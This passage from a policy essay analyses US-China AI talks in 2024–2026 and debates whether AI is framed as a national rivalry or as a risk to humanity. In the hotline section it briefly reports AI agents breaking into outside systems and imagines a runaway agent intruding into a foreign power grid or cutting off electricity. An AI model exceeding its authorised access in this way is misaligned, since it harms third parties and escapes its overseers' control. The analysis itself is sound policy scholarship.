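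Those controls are serious for China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would rent nearly a third of its advanced computing power abroad and get another 7 percent from smuggled chips (Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*). On 1 December China's commerce ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI with its rules on rented computing.

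Which humans are supposed to control AI also matters. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to make sure the answers reflect "core socialist values", and officials have enforced this form of control more visibly than any other. The Chinese Communist Party tolerates no independent centre of power, so it has an obvious reason to fear a machine that might become one. Its leaders could be sincere about loss of control and still be more concerned with the Party's survival than with humanity's.

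Beijing most likely fears losing control of AI and also wants the chips. It is harder to tell how much it would give up for safety, because Chinese leaders did not offer in any of these statements to limit what their own companies may train. Calling for human control does not commit China to anything as long as nobody defines what that control requires.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to them in California. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued no joint statement, and Biden left office without a second round.

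Biden and Xi had more success with a narrower question, agreeing in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was already American policy, but two months earlier, at a conference on military AI in Seoul, China had declined to endorse a document containing a similar principle.

The promise made in Lima remains the clearest limit on AI that the two countries have agreed on. Both governments put it in writing, and anyone can understand what it forbids. They reached it by picking one catastrophic use of AI that neither wanted, without agreeing on how dangerous the technology is in general. Its importance is limited, however, because neither government can check whether the other keeps the promise, and neither had to give up a weapon or a chip to make it.

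### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. A few days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he said that the two countries should improve the governance of AI so that it contributed to the progress of human civilization. He did not say what they would discuss.

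In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the visit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai began their assessment with export controls on advanced chips, and thought the two sides were looking for a manageable way to keep talking over the long term.

By July the talks needed defending in Washington. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that safety talks would give the United States valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That may have been the best argument for sceptical colleagues, but it treats the talks partly as a way of gathering intelligence. Chinese officials could read this argument in the South China Morning Post, and it would have given them reason to say less.

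### The Washington summit, September 2026

The first round of AI talks took place in the United States shortly before Xi's state visit that September. China's commerce ministry said it was part of the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng were in charge.

Officials responsible for security and diplomacy had led the Geneva talks, but two years later AI was on the agenda with tariffs and farm goods. Bessent and He are far more senior than the people who met in Geneva and can get a decision from their presidents quickly. But they also have a trade truce to protect, and either could be tempted to use a warning about AI as a bargaining chip.

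Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. He said in his opening remarks that the two countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control" (quoted in ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

The two governments then published nearly identical accounts of their agreement. Both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry called the dialogue the China-US AI Dialogue. The White House, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two leaders had agreed to use that term in place of AI.

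Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. He told reporters he preferred the term because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He does not mean superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which neither government mentioned in its account of the summit. Beijing doesn't seem to have adopted Trump's term for its own use. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses only "AI". Two months later, a report by the agency used "artificial intelligence" when paraphrasing Xi and "super intelligence" when paraphrasing Trump.

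The two presidents disagreed more about the purpose of the talks. On the day Xi flew home, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him as saying that "they" wanted to stop American progress, without making clear who "they" were. He put the American lead over China at a year or more, about twice ChinaTalk's estimate, and said that a country in the lead does not open up its technology to the other side. So he had agreed to exchange warnings with China but ruled out slowing down or sharing much.

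Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the talks were possible because Trump is confident that the United States is well ahead in AI, which makes him more willing to let officials discuss safety with China. Chan still considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

### The Shenzhen meeting, November 2026

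Bessent described more ambitious plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said the two countries would continue to compete.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The official account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Trump named super intelligence, farm goods and energy as fields for more cooperation.

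Trump then told NBC that both of them thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails. Asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed the definition. This was a change from September, when he had called talk of AI's dangers a hoax. But during the same trip he told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). He called AI almost completely good, with some bad elements that "we have to watch".

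After returning to Washington, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes. If they did, the promise went well beyond the one in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that it appeared in no written statement after the meeting, and in the Chinese account Xi talks about human control without mentioning the armed forces. The published lists of officials at the meeting include no defence minister from either country.

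Bessent also worded the agreement in two ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and then that neither side should launch major operations without human involvement. The first wording would not let a drone pick its own target, while the second would if a general had approved the attack as a whole. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the American government has not said which it means. The second is more likely, because the United States would accept only a non-binding instrument at that month's Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

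Armies also have a strong reason to interpret such a promise loosely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to decide faster than its enemies. An officer with thirty seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but may be able to do little more than agree.

### What counts as an incident, and who picks up the phone

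Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the two governments confirmed that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By 5 December, no report of the round had appeared. It may have been held quietly or postponed. Beijing does announce such meetings when it chooses to. For example, after American and Chinese officials discussed farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, the commerce ministry told the press the next day (Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*).

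The incident channel is also still mostly a plan. Neither government has said publicly who will staff it or what must happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the leaders met. They have also not defined "incident." The investor Stephen Wu asked AFP whether the word covers a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash. Different agencies in each country would handle these, so it is hard to choose the staff before defining the term.

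Some commentators compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The United States and the Soviet Union set up that link in a June 1963 agreement that specified the cable route and the teleprinters at each end. In 1971 they also agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorized event that might set off a nuclear weapon and start a war. The AI channel has no published equivalent of either agreement.

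A hotline also depends on both governments being willing to answer it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. In the September agreement, the two governments partly addressed this problem by also promising to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

Christopher LaRoche gives a reason in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* why the channel could still be valuable. In 2026, American AI agents broke into outside systems. If one of them had got into a Chinese power company's network, engineers there would have seen an intrusion from American computers. LaRoche asks how Washington would convince Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack.

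A warning would help only if the American company noticed what its agent had done and told the government. The Australian breach showed that this can't be taken for granted. An official with enough authority would then have to call Beijing, and the Chinese would have to believe the caller, even though a government that had ordered the attack would tell the same story. The company's records of the agent's activity might persuade them, but could also show China how the agent got in. Trump has said he does not want to open American technology to China, so officials would need rules, agreed in advance, on what they may hand over.

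### Crisis management between rivals

The talks do not securitize AI as a threat to humanity, because neither Xi nor Trump has told the other that AI threatens the survival of the species, and neither has proposed an extraordinary measure in response. Xi's demand for human control comes fairly close to naming the danger. A channel for warnings falls short of an extraordinary measure because it would leave both countries free to train any model.

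Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that strong joint action is very difficult because each has also declared how valuable AI is for competing with the other. The channel they have started to build fits that description, since it is meant to stop an accident from turning into a conflict between two states that expect to remain rivals. Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

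This is ordinary crisis management, at an early stage. The United States and the Soviet Union did the same after the Cuban missile crisis while continuing their arms race. Even people who fear extinction have reason to want such measures, because a government could mistake a runaway AI agent for an enemy attack and start a war. But a hotline helps only after something has gone wrong, and clearing up a misunderstanding between Washington and Beijing would not solve a permanent loss of human control over a machine.

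The talks could still be a start toward shared limits. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the Straits Times that the meetings should be judged by whether officials turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, also saw promise in September's emphasis on working-level contact. Both are right that institutions can outlast the friendship of two presidents, but the two countries have built very little so far.

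In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods is a modest start toward this. If both governments then required the same tests, they would manage the risk at its source, and people in other countries would be safer too. But each would have to restrain its own companies, which neither has yet offered to do for the other's sake.

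Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January, so Bessent and He Lifeng will have to settle tariffs and chips at the same time.

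## What decided which framing prevailed

The talks between Trump and Xi in 2026 left both countries free to train any model they liked. In twelve years, nobody who warned about a danger to humanity had persuaded either government to give up that freedom. Officials and writers who warned about a rival did better, securing subsidies, export controls and, for two weeks in June 2026, a ban on foreign users of two American models.

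| Episode | Speakers | Referent object | Named threat | Measure asked for | State response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warnings, 2014–2017 | Bostrom, Hawking, Musk | Humanity | Superintelligence | Research, some regulation | White House saw little reason to change policy |
| US-China contest, 2016–2022 | China's State Council, Schmidt's commission | Each nation | A rival's lead | Money, skilled people, chip controls | Industrial plans, chip subsidies, export controls |
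| Extinction statement and Bletchley, 2023 | AI scientists, company heads | Humanity | Extinction, loss of control | A six-month pause, or only "priority" | Testing institutes, reporting rules, a non-binding declaration |
| Case for an American race, 2024–early 2025 | Aschenbrenner, a congressional commission | The United States and its allies | China reaching superintelligence first | A government crash programme | No such programme, but support for data centres |
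| Turn to national advantage, 2025 | Trump, Vance, AI companies | American leadership | China, burdensome rules | Fewer rules, faster building | Biden's order revoked, permits eased, some chips sold to China |
| Models as security assets, 2026 | Hegseth, Lutnick | American forces and networks | A supplier's limits, foreign users | Unrestricted military use, no foreign access | Anthropic blacklisted, two models withdrawn for two weeks |
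| Warnings from inside the companies, late 2026 | Coxon, Amodei, Sanders | Humanity, and for Amodei also the United States | Self-improving AI | A slowdown, compulsory tests, a ban | Trump refused, and Congress has passed nothing |
| US-China talks, 2026 | Xi, Trump, Bessent | None named | AI outside human control, misunderstandings | Human control, a channel for warnings | A dialogue and a channel that is still mostly a plan |

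Appeals to national security also failed several times. Congress never funded a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, the Senate refused to block state AI laws, and Trump let Nvidia sell chips to China that would help it catch up.

Part of the difference in outcomes comes from how hard the requests were to grant, rather than from rhetoric. One government can subsidize a chip factory by itself, but a worldwide limit on superintelligence needs at least two governments, each willing to restrain its own companies. People who framed AI as a threat to humanity sometimes got what they asked for when it was easy to grant, such as a testing institute. The table therefore cannot show that their framing caused their failures. The episodes also overlap, since Musk, Schmidt and Amodei each appear in several of them and most of the responses came from Washington.

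### Power, access and belief

In Sears's theory, rivalry is more likely to prevail when the balance of power is unstable, when the people with access to the leader gain from competition, and when the leader doubts the danger.

The balance of power in AI is unstable and hard to see. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what models can do are imprecise. Two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty against nuclear proliferation became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable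 to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading, and they see no comparable understanding about AI.

But the balance was unstable throughout these years, so its instability cannot explain why governments were more receptive in 2023 than in 2025. A comfortable lead did not produce restraint either. Trump's belief that the United States was a year or more ahead may have made him willing to talk to Beijing, but he still refused to slow down.

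The people with access to leaders changed. In 2023 Rishi Sunak quoted the scientists and company heads who had signed the extinction statement. Trump's advisers came largely from investors and companies that wanted to build AI quickly. Transformer notes that Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, and David Sacks had invested in Meta, Amazon and xAI.

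Leaders' beliefs changed at the same time. Krishnan called the idea that general AI was imminent a harmful distraction, "now effectively proven wrong". An official who thinks so has little reason to fear that humans will lose control of AI or that China will gain a decisive lead within a few months. The chip sales are consistent with this view.

Sears imagined a leader torn between fear of the weapon and fear of the enemy. For much of 2025 the Trump administration seems to have felt neither fear very strongly, and it treated AI largely as an industry to promote. Sears's theory does not clearly allow for that outcome. Its second and third conditions still explain the change of 2025 better than anything else does, but both changed with one election, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

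### The missing disaster

After Hiroshima, nobody had to argue that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. Hatz describes the years that followed as one of the brief periods when governments seriously consider proposals that would normally seem naive or extreme. AI has caused nothing comparable, and Trump could dismiss the warnings of September 2026 as fears of "things that won't happen".

Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) first tested the argument that Americans should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The full extent of the attack on Hugging Face became known before the second round, and the researchers changed their script to use it. But respondents in the first round had supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about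 a catastrophe, so fear may matter less to public support than campaigners assume.

The Hugging Face attack moved Amodei to call for a slowdown, and within days of his essay the Republican speaker of the House wanted guardrails. This suggests that incidents help build support for limits. They don't guarantee agreement, since the Baruch Plan failed within eighteen months of Hiroshima, and states agreed to ban biological weapons without needing one.

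A disaster could also strengthen the national security framing. If an AI agent cut off electricity in several American states, officials would first ask whether China had sent it. When Lutnick learned of a flaw in the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable model, he ordered the company to shut out foreigners.

### What companies gain from a race

AI companies have invoked China for years when they wanted money or lighter regulation. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that SB 1047, the state's AI safety bill, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty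 times in its advice on Trump's action plan and used it to support every request, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million for candidates who favour the industry.

Transformer has an interest too, which it discloses. Its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also pays for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. Even so, Altman's pitch and the submissions to the White House are hard to dismiss.

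Commercial interest helps to explain why the United States has so few binding rules for AI developers, but it doesn't explain the security measures well. The 2022 export controls shut Nvidia's best chips out of a large market, and in 2026 the government blacklisted one leading American developer and forced it to switch off two products. Companies also disagree about what winning the AI race requires. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, while Nvidia calls them misguided and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Both can present their positions as ways to win the race, which suggests that companies exploited the national framing more than they created it. American lobbying also can't explain why Beijing has never offered to limit what Chinese companies train.

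### Doubts about verification

A state that limits its own AI while others continue may fall behind, so it has reason to hold back only if it can check that they are holding back too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, treats this need for verification as a likely obstacle to any agreement. Doubt about whether other states would comply was also present in 1946, and Schmidt's commission cited it in 2021 when it refused to support a ban on autonomous weapons.

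Doubt about verification cannot explain why Trump cancelled the reporting rules for American developers, because the US government didn't need foreign inspectors to read reports from its own companies. Nor did it prevent the promise in Lima that humans would control the use of nuclear weapons, even though neither side can check whether the other is keeping that promise. Presumably both could accept it because neither would gain much by secretly breaking it. A government that secretly built superintelligence might gain a great deal, so doubt about verification ought to matter much more for a promise not to build it.

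Governments have not yet reached the point where this doubt would decide the outcome. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys possible verification methods but assumes that key decision-makers are committed to cooperation. Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have asked for inspections in the 2026 talks. If a future president did want a limit on superintelligence, verification would probably be the next serious obstacle.

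### Two attempts to measure the framing

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure how Americans talk about AI and security. They chose twenty-five texts from government bodies, technical experts and two news organizations, CNN and The New York Times. They marked passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "regulation" and "adversary", and counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together. Across the collection, "security" overlapped with "risk" 145 times and with "threat" 90 times.

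Their sharpest contrast is the one between Biden's 2023 executive order, with 20.32 percent of its codings on regulation and 1.60 percent on militarization, and a report by Schmidt's commission, with 3.34 and 10.67 percent. The commission also mentioned China 696 times. (The article cites the commission's interim report of 2019, but such a high count might fit the much longer final report better.)

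They conclude that the framing depends on which institution is speaking. Most of the threat-based government texts they studied came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they had too few texts to be sure that the president made the difference.

Some of the contrast comes from the type of document. An executive order tells agencies what to do, so it is bound to discuss regulation, and Congress had told the commission to consider defence. The researchers picked the twenty-five texts themselves, so the sample cannot show what is typical of American debate, and they report no check of whether a second person would have coded the passages the same way. Their method also measures only what the documents say. Biden's order scored low on militarization, although his administration had imposed the chip controls a year earlier.

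Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. In each set of texts, they identified terms that appeared within the same fifteen-word window more often than chance would predict. They then mapped these links as a network for each government to find the best-connected terms.

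All three governments write about safety and risk, but they link "safety" to different words. In the European texts, "safety" is most closely tied to "health", and the most influential terms concern product certification. In the American texts, "safety" is linked to "robustness" and "reliability", and the influential terms are areas of use such as education, employment and finance. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* (safety or security) is linked to "stability", and the influential terms concern labelling generated content.

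Guo and Zhang conclude that similar rhetoric led to different institutions because each government treated AI as something it already knew how to govern. The EU certifies it as a product, the United States manages its performance as a system, and China supervises it as a service that could disturb public order. They think international coordination can therefore fail even when everyone sincerely wants it.

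The European result rests on hundreds of windows, but the American one is fragile because the link between safety and robustness seems to rest on a single use of the word "robustness". A word that occurs once falls into fifteen overlapping windows, and Guo and Zhang's table lists exactly fifteen for "robustness" in the American texts. Guo and Zhang also acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do.

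They go too far in using this finding to dismiss rivalry, since Washington and Beijing can compete for military power whatever each means by "safety". But it does help explain why governments that agreed at Bletchley that catastrophic harm was possible followed quite different rules at home afterwards. Even successfully securitizing AI as a threat to humanity might not produce a common policy.

### Does talk of a race change minds?

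The best experiment on race framing predates ChatGPT by several years. For GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers randomly assigned Americans to read one of three short news articles or none. One article quoted a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Musk warning that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages.

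Only Musk's warning made a clear difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The nationalist article did not increase support for that investment, and Hawking's appeal to humanity did not increase support for cooperation. Many participants saw no conflict between the two policies.

This does not show that race talk has little effect, because everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The researchers could therefore measure only the added effect of reading another article. They did not test whether race framing reduces support for safety rules, which is the effect its critics worry about most.

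An informal experiment on the website LessWrong, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, asked some participants to imagine being a leader whose advisers see a threat to national survival and unanimously recommend a military strike. Of those who read the scenario, 38 percent authorized the strike. Everyone who read the scenario was also asked how likely cooperation was, and their estimates were higher than the control group's. For example, they gave a 28 percent chance that the United States and China would allow inspections of each other's AI laboratories within a hundred years, compared with 23 percent in the control group. The combined result was only just statistically significant, and people who expect cooperation don't necessarily support it.

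Surveys conflict on how far the public accepts the race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that opinion broadly matches the White House's framing. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. People can want both U.S. leadership and stricter rules, and their answers depend on whether a pollster makes them choose. Opinion also differs by party. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54 percent of Republicans considered U.S. leadership in AI important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats.

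*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a more careful test, conducted in December 2025 in seven countries, including the United States and China. In this conjoint experiment, people chose between policy packages whose features varied at random, so researchers could work out how much each feature mattered. People generally put safety ahead of innovation and preferred international rules to national ones.

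Public opinion has therefore been a weak constraint on governments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 poll in which 70 percent of American voters agreed with the extinction statement, yet no government then imposed a pause. If the public were the enabling audience, the statement would count as a successful securitizing move. But the people who could act on it were presidents and their advisers, whom few researchers can run experiments on.

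### When national measures protect everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells partly answer Sears by arguing that whom a government sets out to protect (the "referent object") matters less than how it describes the threat and which measure it picks, so a government that thinks only of its own citizens can still make everyone safer.

Suppose Washington fears that terrorists will use an AI model to design a pathogen and release it in Chicago. It requires developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. An epidemic that began in Chicago would soon reach Delhi, so these rules also protect people in India. Beijing might adopt similar rules without a treaty at first, because governments generally want to keep private groups from acquiring the means of mass violence. If a Chinese company later released a model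 without such safeguards, Washington would need Beijing's help, but both governments would already have experts and rules to build an agreement on. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think states came to ban biological weapons in much this way.

The same can happen when the threat is a rival. Suppose Washington makes AI companies protect their model weights because it fears Chinese spies. Defences that can stop a state's intelligence service should also stop most criminal gangs, who might otherwise copy the weights, remove the safeguards and use the model to attack hospitals in any country. If fewer groups have powerful models, any later agreement also needs fewer parties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that international cooperation might be unnecessary if strong chip controls and very secure weights preserved the American lead. That would be enough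 only if American companies used the lead carefully, and neither measure requires them to.

The argument fails when a measure works by weakening a rival. An army that gives its drones better AI gains an advantage only while its enemy has nothing as good, so the enemy has to respond. As the contest speeds up, both sides have less time for testing. At the extreme, a government that believes its rival is close to a decisive AI system might bomb the rival's data centres first, and nobody outside the winning country would be safer.

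One way to tell the two kinds of measure apart is to ask whether a government would want its rival to do the same. The United States would welcome China screening DNA orders and keeping its most dangerous models away from criminals, but would be alarmed if China built better autonomous weapons.

Loss of control is a harder case. Securing a model's weights helps prevent theft, but it doesn't stop the model from misbehaving on its owner's computers. In principle, concern for the nation could be enough to make a government careful, because an uncontrollable system would first threaten the country that built it. Rendall and colleagues appeal to this American interest when they urge the United States to improve AI safety on its own as well as with others. But a president who expects a rival to go ahead anyway may prefer a risky American system to a risky Chinese one.

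Sears is therefore more convincing about superintelligence, where safety may require the great powers to hold back together, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells about terrorists and criminals. National measures since 2014 have aimed both to prevent misuse and to outcompete rivals. Trump's action plan called for DNA screening and tests of models for knowledge about weapons, but the larger efforts, such as the chip subsidies and the removal of safety rules, were meant to get ahead of China.

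### The case for treating AI as a risk

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk-based regulation to treating AI as either kind of emergency, and would like AI eventually to become a matter for normal politics. A rule that names no enemy is easier for a rival to copy. It also leaves room for other concerns, such as jobs and privacy, and officials can revise it as they learn. They concede that constant talk of risk can make insecurity seem permanent and lead people to police their own behaviour.

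Abiri reaches a similar position from the national side, and a government that cares nothing for the rest of humanity could follow his advice.

Biden's reporting rules were the main American example of risk-based regulation, and Trump cancelled them within hours of taking office. A law passed by Congress would have been harder to remove. Risk-based rules also work best when accidents are frequent and small enough to learn from, as in aviation, and less well against a failure that might happen only once. Test results achieve little unless somebody has the authority to stop a model that fails.

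For misuse by terrorists, cyberattacks and careless companies, risk-based regulation looks better than either security framing, because one country can start it alone, without an enemy to justify it. But to limit superintelligence worldwide, governments would have to halt some of their most valuable companies and monitor those of a rival, and even Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think such compulsory control would probably require securitizing AI first.
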